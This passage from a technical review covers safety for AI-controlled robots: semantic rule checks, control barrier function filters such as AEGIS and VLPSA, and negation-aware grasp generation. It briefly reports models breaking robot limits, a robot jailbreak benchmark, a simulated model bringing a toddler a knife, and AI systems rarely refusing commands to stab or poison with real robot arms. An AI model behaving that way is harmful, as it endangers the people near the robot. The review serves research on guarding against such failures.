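Models find it easier to judge an instruction than to keep to the limits of a particular robot. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests whether models keep to such limits, using a second version of ASIMOV that includes rules about how much a robot may lift or how far it may reach. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every leading model tested broke these limits at least 30 percent of the time when it also had to reason about physics and images. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

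Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, its planning model from July 2026, follows safety instructions and detects people better than its predecessor. Hansen and Xu write that it stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the benchmark also covers decisions to stop or continue.

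In November, Google released another benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do something forbidden. Google reported 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

A factory that uses these judgements would still need its safety controller. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that stopping when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

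### Exact rules and judged rules

Suppose a robot must never hand over a knife blade-first. A formal rule needs detectors for the knife, the direction of the blade and the act of handing it over. If all three are correct, the checker blocks every violation. But the rule doesn't cover scissors, and it still allows the robot to lay the knife on the table with its blade towards the person.

One of the generated constitutions contains the rule "I should pass objects to humans safely and respectfully", which covers knives, scissors and hot mugs without naming them, but the model has to decide what "safely" means each time. In a live test, Sermanet and colleagues pointed a camera at a cutting board, and their model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. In another case it refused to let someone cut a banana, because the constitution protected fragile items. The best constitution had an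 error rate of 12 percent. A robot in a real kitchen would probably refuse harmless instructions less often than that, since the benchmark includes many difficult cases.

Judged rules also depend on perception, and good answers to written questions can hide this. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but did so much less often when they controlled a simulated robot in it, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so that figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in a home.

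Models can also fail to object when the instruction itself is dangerous, and asking a model for permission in plain language is a weak safeguard if it seldom refuses. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September 2026 test in which researchers gave three AI systems control of real two-armed robots and asked them to perform five hazardous tasks. The systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

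Rules about order and quantity suit a formal checker best. *VerAct* (Nguyen) tested both a formal checker and self-checking by language models, in software agents rather than robots. Having the models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41 percent, mainly because they got confused about time and made arithmetic errors. A symbolic checker allowed no violations in 28,080 runs, and the agents succeeded in 80.1 percent of them. Formal checkers are also fast, because each step only requires looking up the next state. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a correct decision can come too late when a robot has milliseconds to react.

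A robot can use both kinds of check and carry out an action only if both allow it. If each check misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 1 percent get past both. But the errors overlap when both checks use the same camera or the same list of hazards. *LEASH* (2026), a safety layer for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, has three separate gates, but they share one safety policy with the planner, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past all of them. Using two checks also blocks more harmless actions. If the formal checker blocks 2 percent of harmless actions and the model blocks 5 percent, together they block up to 7 percent.

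## Safety filters: correcting a learned policy's commands near an obstacle

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It lets harmless commands through and changes the others as little as possible, so that the arm stays out of the forbidden region and can keep working. A rule checker can reject "pour" because the task plan names that action, but a VLA such as π0.5 outputs only small gripper movements, many times a second, with no action names. A factory safety controller could monitor those movements, but it would stop the task every time the arm came too close to a glass.

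Developers can also make the policy itself safer by training it on collision-free demonstrations, which Cui and colleagues found helpful but not sufficient, or by setting cost limits during reinforcement learning, as SafeVLA does. A filter needs no retraining, and a user can give it a new prohibition just before a task.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Most of these filters use a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the method back to the 1940s. An engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative in the forbidden region. For a wine glass, h can be the distance from the gripper to the edge of a padded volume around the glass. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and the filter must keep a robot that starts in this set from ever leaving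 it.

A theorem by Nagumo gives the condition for this. If ḣ is the rate at which h changes, then under mild conditions the robot stays in the safe set exactly when

ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

A gripper at the boundary must not move into the prohibited region. This condition doesn't limit the gripper's motion until it reaches the boundary, and a real gripper that arrives at 50 cm/s can't stop instantly. Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the safe set, which is safe but prevents the gripper from ever moving closer to the glass.

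A control barrier function allows h to fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is to multiply h by a constant, also written α. With α = 2 per second, a gripper 10 cm from the boundary may approach it at up to 20 cm/s. At 2 cm the limit is 4 cm/s, and at the boundary it is zero.

| Distance to boundary | Speed limit, α = 2 per second | Speed limit, α = 10 per second |
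|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 20 cm/s | 100 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 10 cm/s | 50 cm/s |
| 2 cm | 4 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 0 cm | 0 cm/s | 0 cm/s |

A gripper that always approaches at the maximum speed allowed by α = 2 halves its distance to the boundary about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches it. A larger α lets the gripper approach faster and brake later. If an error has already put the gripper inside the region, the same inequality requires it to move back out. At a depth of 1 cm, h is −1 cm, so with α = 2 the gripper must move outwards at 2 cm/s or more.

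### Choosing the nearest permitted command

The policy proposes a velocity u_nom, and the filter looks for the closest velocity u that obeys the speed limit:

minimize |u − u_nom|² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. If the policy's command already obeys the limit, it is the solution and passes through unchanged. Otherwise, when there is only one obstacle, a formula gives the answer. If n is the direction pointing straight away from the obstacle, then

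u = u_nom − (n · u_nom + αh) n

Suppose the gripper is 2 cm from the boundary around a cereal box, and the policy commands 12 cm/s along the box and 15 cm/s towards it. With α = 2, the filter cuts the approach speed to 4 cm/s and leaves the 12 cm/s along the box unchanged. The virtual walls of admittance-type surgical robots also limit only the approach speed, but they act only at the boundary, while the filter starts earlier. Khatib's repulsive field also starts early, but it pushes on the arm even when the arm is already moving away. Both the field and the filter can leave the gripper stuck in front of a wide box, because neither plans a way round.

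The formula assumes that the command sets the arm's velocity. Some arms take torque commands, which change only the acceleration, so the filter has to begin braking before the speed limit is reached. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, handle this by applying the rule twice. They define

h₂ = ḣ + αh

which measures how far the arm is below its speed limit, and then limit how fast h₂ may fall.

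A safety filter for a whole arm must enforce many conditions at once, covering each link, each obstacle and the limits of each joint. Morton and Pavone enforced 168 of them in simulation, at more than 1,000 updates a second. They also found that the filter should judge how close a safe command is to the original by its effect on the task. A filter that minimizes only the change in joint speeds can move the gripper off course even when another combination of joint movements would have kept it on target.

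With so many conditions, sometimes no command satisfies them all. Morton and Pavone then turn the hard constraints into soft ones, allowing violations at a large penalty, and acknowledge that this no longer guarantees safety. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Grasp Execution Without a Planner*, relax the goal instead. Their filter must obey every prohibition but may delay progress towards the grasp. In simulation, an arm and a humanoid with the same kind of hand lifted 46 of 50 objects amid clutter and moving obstacles. Relaxing the goal seems the better default, although it can't help when two prohibitions contradict each other.

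### Keeping water away from a laptop

The filter needs a function h, and using the distance to the nearest surface as h prevents only collisions. The filter would still let a robot carry a cup of water 30 cm above a laptop, where a spill could damage it. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* was an early attempt to supply rules against such hazards automatically. Its software builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 depth-camera images and labels the objects in it. It then queries GPT-4o about each object, given what the robot is holding, such as whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above the laptop. It repeats each query several times and takes the majority answer.

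If the answer is yes, the software copies the laptop's points upwards until they are beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth shape around the original and the copy. This creates a forbidden column of air over the laptop, and h is positive outside it. If the robot is carrying a dry sponge instead, GPT-4o flags nothing and the software doesn't add the column.

GPT-4o also determines whether the robot should be cautious near an object, which changes α, the function that limits approach speed. In one demonstration with a cup of water and some books, the researchers replaced α(h) = h² with h²/4, which cut the gripper's maximum approach speed to a quarter. They made the rule against tilting the cup a penalty rather than a hard constraint because another hard constraint would have left the filter without a solution more often.

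On a test set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 78 percent when it had to list all the rules at once, and only 29 percent of the rules it proposed were correct. Asking about one relationship at a time raised these figures to 99 and 60 percent. The other 40 percent of the proposed rules were unnecessary, but an unnecessary prohibition is a better error than a missing one, because it restricts the robot's movement without endangering the laptop.

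The researchers then had a person steer a real arm carrying a cup of water around a laptop and some books. Without a filter, the arm broke at least one constraint 59 percent of the time. A filter that prevented only collisions and other physical violations reduced this to 42 percent, and the full filter reduced it to zero. The zero covers only the constraints GPT-4o had inferred, so violations of any it missed were not counted. In a real kitchen, the filter also corrected learned policies, stopping one from putting a metal cup in a microwave and another from putting a spray can on a stove. These scenes were static except for what the robot moved.

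### AEGIS: a filter for π0.5

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, applied a control barrier function to a VLA. Their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Two depth cameras supply the 3D points inside the box. The software discards the farthest 20 percent from the centre as likely errors, then keeps the largest cluster.
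4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper.
5. During the task, the filter corrects each of π0.5's commands to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

To calculate h, the software places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If the distance is positive, the plane separates the two. The software keeps adjusting the plane to find a large separation, so that the filter doesn't block harmless movements. This takes about 0.36 milliseconds per command, a small fraction of the time π0.5 needs.

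Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with it in the robot's path. The robot attempts each of the 32 scenarios 50 times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. A collision doesn't end the attempt, so a robot can knock over a wine bottle and still succeed.

The tasks fall into four groups. Three vary the layout, the goal or the target object, and the fourth contains longer tasks with several steps. When π0.5 could both move and rotate the gripper, the results were:

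| Tasks | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, AEGIS | Success, π0.5 alone | Success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter quadrupled the share of collision-free attempts. It also raised the success rate, even though it only restricts the robot. Hu and colleagues explain that π0.5 often failed because of its own collisions, for example when it knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. The success rate fell only on the long tasks.

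### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified and located the right obstacle, cleaning the points has removed no part of it, each ellipsoid completely encloses its object, and the two ellipsoids start apart. In practice, 31 percent of attempts with AEGIS included a collision because these assumptions often fail.

If the vision-language model names the wrong object, or the detector outlines the wrong part of the image, the filter keeps the gripper away from something harmless. Even a correct answer protects only one object, because the model names just one. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS with the obstacle's true name supplied, and collisions still occurred in 27 percent of attempts. They counted collisions differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but misnaming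 is clearly not the only cause of collisions.

The ellipsoid can also be too small. Discarding the farthest fifth of the points removes stray measurements, but it can remove the neck of a bottle or the handle of a mug. The ellipsoid is certain to enclose only the remaining points, so the proof's assumption that it encloses the whole object can fail.

Like VoxPoser, AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the forearm can hit the obstacle without affecting h. The gripper's ellipsoid also has a fixed size, so it doesn't cover a long object the gripper is holding.

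The proof assumes continuous correction, but the simulated robot received a new command only 20 times a second. AEGIS uses α = 10 per second, so the gap can shrink by up to half between two commands (10 × 0.05 seconds = 0.5). With α above 20, a permitted command could carry the gripper across the boundary before the next correction.

### When a correction confuses the policy

π0.5 learned its movements from demonstrations, and the filter can take the arm to places that no demonstration covered. Suppose that every demonstration carried a bowl 10 to 20 cm above the table, and a carton 25 cm tall now stands in the way. The policy commands the gripper forwards. The filter removes the part of the motion that leads into the carton's ellipsoid, and what remains slides the gripper up and over the curved surface. It ends up 30 cm above the table, where the camera images look unlike anything in the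 training data.

The policy's next command may then make no sense. The gripper could hover, wander off or let go of the bowl, and the filter would allow this as long as the gripper stayed clear of the carton. Hu and colleagues call this problem safety-induced distribution shift. They saw robots avoid the obstacle, rise to heights rare in training, and fail to return to the task.

The filter can do this more often on long tasks, since the robot passes the obstacles several times. That would explain why success on those tasks fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. But when π0.5 could move the gripper without rotating it, AEGIS raised success on the long tasks from 35.8 to 43.8 percent. So the filter doesn't always lower success on long tasks, and the averages don't show how much of the drop came from distribution shift.

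Hu and colleagues suggest training the policy on more of the states that a filter creates. This would help, though it gives up part of the advantage of not having to retrain.

### Correcting commands while the policy generates them

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) moves the correction inside the policy. π0.5 generates ten commands at a time through flow matching, which starts with random commands and refines them in ten steps until they form a sensible movement. AEGIS corrects the finished commands one by one, so the policy cannot adapt the rest of the movement.

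English and colleagues instead check the unfinished movement after every refinement. Their software adds up the ten commands to predict the gripper's path, then calculates the gap to each obstacle at every point and subtracts a 1 cm margin. Each gap must be at least a tenth of the one before. If any gap breaks this rule, the software finds the smallest change to the ten commands that fixes the whole path. The policy then continues refining the corrected version, so later refinements can fit the remaining commands around the detour. The arm also turns earlier, because the software predicts a collision several commands ahead.

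On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues' method avoided collisions in 82.81 percent of attempts and succeeded in 81.62 percent. They compare it with the translation-only version of AEGIS, which scored 77.85 and 68.13 percent. The comparison favours their method because the simulator gave it the obstacles' exact positions, while AEGIS had to estimate them from images. Given that advantage, a gain of five percentage points in collision avoidance is unimpressive.

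The results on long tasks are more persuasive. The success rate was 76.75 percent with the new method and 43.75 percent with AEGIS. Better collision avoidance can't explain that gap, because the two methods had similar collision-free rates (82.5 and 79.6 percent). The gap is consistent with the idea that a policy copes better with corrections it can build on, although exact obstacle positions may also have reduced unnecessary detours.

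The method guards only the gripper, and attempts took about 14 percent more time steps on average. In one scenario, 46 percent of attempts were collision-free, compared with 78 percent for AEGIS, possibly because the simplified shapes left too little clearance.

### Guarding the whole arm and what it holds

VLPSA, built by Wilkinson and colleagues, protects the whole arm and doesn't need to name obstacles. It divides the workspace into small cells and marks each one as free or occupied. It then fixes h at zero on every surface and solves Poisson's equation, which also describes the shape of a stretched membrane under a steady load. The solution, h, is smooth and positive in the free space between surfaces. One calculation covers all the obstacles, whatever their shapes.

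The filter applies the speed limit at hundreds of points spread over the arm. To protect the parts of the arm between these points, it enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between neighbouring points, much as a motion planner adds a margin to cover the gaps between checks. When the gripper picks up an object, the software adds points around it.

Smaller cells give a more accurate map but take longer to process. Updating a map of the whole workspace with 1 cm cells took 262 milliseconds, which is too slow for moving obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells around the task. An update then takes 8.5 milliseconds.

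They compared the systems on SafeLIBERO under one set of rules. "Both" means that the robot completed the task without a collision.

| System | Collision-free | Success | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, and the two were about equal on the combined measure. In about 14 percent of attempts, AEGIS completed the task but hit something, compared with 3 percent for VLPSA. If the obstacle is a person's hand, leaving a task unfinished is much better than a collision.

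Protecting the held object made a large difference, but protecting the rest of the arm probably mattered less here. Wilkinson and colleagues note that most collisions to avoid in SafeLIBERO involve the gripper, so the benchmark doesn't fully test a filter for the whole arm.

In some of the unfinished tasks, the filter and the policy worked against each other. When the tasks varied the target object, π0.5 sometimes left its intended path and reached for an object that the filter was protecting. The policy kept commanding the robot toward it while the filter kept the robot away, and success on these tasks fell from 49.5 to 39.0 percent. However, the share of attempts that were both successful and collision-free rose from 20.8 to 38.2 percent.

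On a real arm, VLPSA built its map from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. In one continuous trial, the robot twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The trial shows the system can run fast enough on real hardware, but one trial is too few to estimate how often it fails.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates its obstacle only once, at the start, so if someone then moves the obstacle, the filter keeps the arm away from the old position instead of the new one. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm, and follows the obstacle by tracking points on it from one camera image to the next. Across six simulated conditions, most with a moving obstacle, collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 percent of attempts. A small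 real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

The tracker updates every quarter of a second. The simulated obstacles moved at 5 cm/s, so the filter's estimate of their position could be off by more than a centimetre. The speed limit also ignores the obstacle's motion. If a gripper 2 cm away may approach at 20 cm/s and the obstacle is moving towards it at 5 cm/s, the gap closes at 25 cm/s. VLPSA's condition includes a term for changes in the scene, which corrects for this as long as the map is updated quickly enough.

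Agarwal and Raghunathan state that the guarantee doesn't hold for the working system, and treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. The most worrying detail is that when no command satisfies all the conditions, the software records the event and sends the policy's original command unfiltered. Holding the arm still would usually be safer, unless the obstacle is about to hit it.

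A filter that treats everything as an obstacle would stop the robot from grasping its target, so VLPSA clears the target from its map. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes finding the target through the policy's own attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the output, which removes the need for a separate model to name the target. However, the filter then relies on the policy it is supposed to correct. If the policy attends to the wrong object, the filter could stop treating that object as an obstacle.

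### Filters that learn when it is too late

Distance alone doesn't show whether the arm can still stop. Reachability analysis, another basis for safety filters, looks ahead. For each state x, it calculates

V(x) = the smallest h on the way ahead, if the robot does its best to stay safe

If V is negative, the robot will enter the forbidden region whatever it does, so a reachability filter has to act while V is still positive. For example, a gripper moving towards a glass at 1 m/s that can only brake in a straight line, at 5 m/s², needs 10 cm to stop. At 15 cm from the boundary, it can stop with 5 cm to spare, so V is 5 cm. At 6 cm, the current distance h is still positive, but the gripper will end up 4 cm inside even if it brakes immediately, so V is −4 cm.

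The classical calculation needs a known forbidden region, an exact model of the robot, and a state with only a few dimensions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* replaces it with a neural network that learns through trial and error in simulation. The network receives camera images, the proposed command, and a written prohibition such as "avoid the milk box", and estimates how safe the outcome will be. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples alternative commands and chooses the one closest to the proposed command that passes.

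One network can therefore enforce many prohibitions, but not reliably. In a task where the robot had to place a block while avoiding named objects, the filter reduced collisions from 76 to 46 percent of attempts, but success fell from 100 to 40 percent. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 percent, and the robot wiped 6 percent of the dirt instead of 62 percent. Better vision alone would not fix this, since the collision rate in the block-placing task was still 46 percent with exact object positions from the simulator.

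The filter did respond to the wording of the prohibition. When the researchers steered the gripper towards an object, it made contact 26 percent of the time if the prohibition named that object and 74 percent if it didn't. For objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so naming the object made much less difference.

Training such a network requires examples of failure, and the researchers hoped vision-language models could label them. The best of the eleven they tested, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 (which Google has since replaced), recognized only 56.4 percent of the violations in still images. They used distances from the simulator as labels instead, which works for "avoid the milk box" but not for a rule about spilling or leaving something unstable.

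### A humanoid at an electrical panel

A safety filter can also correct a person's commands. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled the arms of a Unitree G1 next to two wall-mounted switches. The robot had to operate one switch and stay away from the other.

Someone marks the cabinets, handles and walls in an image from the robot's head camera, and the software builds boxes around them. The operator then selects a target switch, which the software removes from the list of obstacles. The filter keeps the robot's tool at least 5 cm from the other switch and the walls. If the tool reaches that limit and the operator keeps pushing towards them, the arm returns to its starting position and waits for permission to resume.

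The robot operated the chosen switch in 10 of 12 rounds. In the other two, the operator had changed the target to a switch that the tool couldn't reach from where the robot stood. In every round, the operator deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong switch, and the robot never touched it. The tool came as close as 49.04 mm, slightly inside the 50 mm limit, probably because the arm lagged behind its commands. The switches were not live, so the tests didn't cover sparks or electrical interference.

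In one round, the tool moved past the edge of the box around the wrong switch, where the software could no longer calculate a valid direction away from it. The arm stopped for 61 seconds, until the operator ordered it back. Stopping is safer than sending an unchecked command, as the filter by Agarwal and Raghunathan does, but the software could not recover by itself.

Removing the whole target from the obstacles also permits more contact than the task requires. In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues had a robot with a three-fingered hand press a button surrounded by a guard. When the filter allowed the hand to touch any part of the target, one unusual movement pressed the middle finger against the guard with up to 9 N of force. They then limited contact to the pad of the index finger on the button and restricted how the finger could move at each stage of the press. With both limits,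 the robot completed all nine attempts without forbidden contact, compared with five of nine for unfiltered control. The real robot had a single rigid tool instead of fingers, so experiments on it could not test these finer permissions.

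## Grasp generation: telling a robot hand which part not to touch

A safety filter can treat a vase as an obstacle, but not a mug that the robot has to pick up. If the user wants the hand to hold the mug's body and leave the handle free, the forbidden region is part of the target, so the prohibition has to affect the choice of grasp.

### How a generator chooses a grasp

Software for a two-fingered gripper usually proposes many gripper positions, scores them and picks the best. A five-fingered hand can hold an object in many more ways. Describing a grasp by the Shadow Hand, a common research model, takes 28 numbers: three for position, three for orientation and 22 for the finger joints. Researchers often train a neural network, called a grasp generator, to produce these numbers from the object's shape and a written instruction.

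*DextER* (Lee, Park and Cho, 2026) describes a generator that predicts which finger segments will touch the object and where, then predicts a hand pose based on those contacts. Like a language model, it produces one item at a time and can't revise earlier ones. In simulation, 67 percent of its grasps on unfamiliar objects succeeded, compared with 62 percent for a version that skipped contact prediction. The final pose follows the predicted contacts only roughly, with 79 percent of them within 1 cm of the intended finger segment.

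A user can also fix some of DextER's contacts in advance, but this only specifies where to touch. If the user fixes the thumb and index finger on a knife's handle, the other three fingers can still land on the blade.

### When naming a part means touching it

DextER was trained on DexGYSNet, a dataset of grasps with 49,433 instructions. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, searched these instructions for words such as "avoid", "never" and "without" and found only 23 that contained one. Of these, 18 warned against an outcome such as spilling, and five forbade touching a named part.

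When Kim and colleagues told DextER to grasp one part and avoid another, it often touched the forbidden part. They hypothesize that the generator may have learned to treat any named part as a place to touch, because almost every part named in training was one. "Do not touch the body" would then make the body another target. Vision-language models also tend to confuse negated statements with positive ones. DextER may instead have simply ignored the second half of the instruction.

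The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive. In several of the examples shown, the hand grasps the forbidden part as if the instruction had asked for it. A direct test would delete the negative clause and generate one grasp per instruction. If the hand then touched the body less often, the mention of the body must have attracted it. The main comparison doesn't include this test, so it can't show whether the negative clause has no effect on DextER's grasps or draws them toward the forbidden part.

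### Steering a grasp away from the forbidden part

Kim and colleagues' method needs no negative training examples. Given the instruction "Grasp the mug by the body, but never touch the handle", a language model, Gemma 4, produces a positive instruction, "Grasp the mug by the body", and a list of the mug's parts with the handle marked as forbidden. The software also writes a contrasting prompt, "Grasp the mug by the handle", which is phrased positively because the generator was trained only on positive instructions.

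A second model, Find3D, then locates the forbidden part by giving every point on the mug's surface one name from the list. The points named "handle" form the forbidden region.

A new generator produces the grasp in 25 refinement steps, using flow matching as π0.5 does. Unlike DextER, it adjusts the hand pose and up to eight contact points together, so it can revise any of them until the last step and correct a grasp that is heading for the handle.

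To find out where a contact is heading, the software extends its current motion to the end of the process. If x is the contact's position, v its velocity and t the progress from 0 to 1, the predicted final position is

x̂ = x + (1 − t)v

At t = 0.4, a contact with a velocity of 5 cm per unit of t has a predicted 3 cm left to travel. If the prediction is within 5 cm of the handle, the software pushes the contact sideways. It calculates one velocity from the instruction to grasp the body, v_A, and another from the contrasting prompt, v_B. The difference v_A − v_B points away from a handle grasp. The software keeps only g, the part of this difference at right angles to v_A, and applies

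v = v_A + 4g

A two-dimensional example shows why the right angle matters. Let v_A = (3, 0) and v_B = (4, 1), so v_A − v_B = (−1, −1). Adding four times this whole difference to v_A gives (−1, −4), which reverses the contact's progress towards the body. The sideways part of the difference is (0, −1), and adding four times that to v_A gives (3, −4), so the contact keeps its original speed towards the body while it veers away from the handle.

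The software refines 16 candidate grasps in parallel and twice discards the less promising ones. It scores each candidate by its predicted contacts. If d_F is their smallest distance to the forbidden region and d_O their smallest distance to the object, the score is

Φ = ½ min(d_F / 2 cm, 1) + ½ (1 − min(d_O / 3 cm, 1))

A candidate that touches the mug and stays at least 2 cm from the handle scores 1. If it comes within 1 cm of the handle, it scores 0.75. The software then draws 16 candidates at random from the existing ones, with probabilities proportional to e^(20Φ), where Φ is the score. A candidate that scores 1 is therefore about 150 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.75, and the best candidates usually appear several times in the new set. Each candidate keeps its best score so far, so one that looked safe at the first check can survive the second even if it has since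 turned towards the handle.

Finally, the software reconstructs the whole hand's surface for each candidate grasp, because a knuckle can touch the handle even when every predicted contact avoids it. It then returns the candidate closest to the mug among those that clear the handle by a set margin.

The prohibition is still a soft constraint. The score only ranks candidates, and a grasp that touches the handle scores 0.5, the same as one that avoids the handle but misses the mug by 3 cm. If every candidate fails the final check, the software relaxes the margin and returns the one with the smallest violation, although returning no grasp would be safer for a sharp blade.

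### NegGrasp

Kim and colleagues also used the objects and grasps in DexGYSNet to build NegGrasp, a benchmark of 6,928 instructions covering 20 object categories. They forbade a part only if at least one known grasp touched it and at least one other stayed more than 10 mm away. Forbidding the bottom of a mug would test nothing, since no grasp touches it, and forbidding the body of a bowl would leave no possible grasp.

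A grasp counts as a violation if any point on the hand comes within 4 mm of the forbidden part. Constraint-aware success requires the hand to avoid that part and touch the part it was supposed to grasp. A separate measure, here called "stable and compliant", requires the grasp to hold in a physics simulator without a violation.

| System | Violations | Constraint-aware success | Stable and compliant |
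|---|---|---|---|
| DextER, raw instruction | 57.9% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| DextER, split instruction, best of 16 | 29.9% | 51.5% | 31.0% |
| New generator, split instruction, best of 16 | 19.6% | 58.6% | 38.3% |
| Full method with steering | 17.2% | 61.5% | 38.7% |

Most of the drop in violations came before any steering. Splitting the instruction and choosing the best of 16 grasps cut DextER's violation rate by 28 points, and changing the generator cut it by another 10. Steering cut it by only 2.4 more. The rate typically varied by about 2.3 points between runs of the same system, so this is weak evidence that steering reduces violations.

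DexGYS, an older generator trained on the same data, violated 55.3 percent of the raw instructions. This fits the view that the violations come from the data rather than DextER's design. Even the full method produced stable, violation-free grasps less than 40 percent of the time, so it would often fail on a real task.

### Why the copies need noise

The two parts of the steering had very different effects when Kim and colleagues added them one at a time.

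| Sampling method | Violations | Stable and compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, no steering | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Sideways push added | 17.8% | 31.0% |
| Resampling added, no noise | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| Noise added | 17.2% | 38.7% |

The sideways push made grasps less stable because it moved the hand away from the kinds of grasp the generator had learned. Resampling restored stability but raised violations to 28.3 percent, higher than with no steering.

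The cause was a loss of variety among the candidates. Without noise, each refinement step is deterministic, so two copies of a candidate end up as the same grasp. The 16 candidates shrank to between two and five distinct ones, leaving few options for the final check. Half of the score rewards closeness to the object, and the surviving candidates were the ones that scored well on that half.

If each distinct candidate independently had a 70 percent chance of touching the handle, all of them would touch it 34 percent of the time with three candidates, but only 0.3 percent with 16. Real candidates tend to share errors, so the difference is smaller in practice. When Kim and colleagues ran the full method with only four candidates, the violation rate was 28.8 percent, almost the same as with the duplicates. This suggests that the lack of distinct candidates explains most of the increase.

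To fix this, they add a little random noise at every step, with a correction designed to keep the overall distribution of grasps the same. Copies then separate within one step, and all 16 candidates stay distinct.

### Mugs, missing parts and simulated hands

The results exclude 50 of the 2,843 test cases because the software couldn't locate a forbidden part in them. A robot in that situation would have no region to avoid and should probably refuse. The method also enforces only the first forbidden part. If someone says to avoid both the blade and the tip of a knife, the tip may get no protection.

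Mugs make up 64 percent of the test cases, and their forbidden part is always the handle. Kim and colleagues therefore average the results over 27 combinations of object category and forbidden part, so that mug handles count only once. If every case counts equally, the violation rate is 70.5 percent for DextER with raw instructions and 6.9 percent for the full method. The method is evidently much better at avoiding mug handles than most other parts. The other 26 combinations have 999 cases in total, about 38 each, which may be why the averaged violation rate varies so much between runs.

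Kim and colleagues tested only in simulation, with one object per scene. Like the box test in graspit-py, the benchmark checks only the final hand pose, so a finger that brushes the blade on its way to the handle would not count as a violation.

### Ranking grasps by part

A robot with a simple gripper can rank existing candidate grasps by the part of the object they touch. *OVAL-Grasp* (Tong, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) does this with a heatmap. Given the task, GPT-4o lists the parts to grasp and the parts to avoid, and a segmentation model outlines them in the camera image. The software gives the whole object a positive value, then raises it on the parts to grasp and lowers it on the parts to avoid. It scores each candidate by the heatmap's values at the point where the gripper would make contact and the point where its line of approach meets the object.

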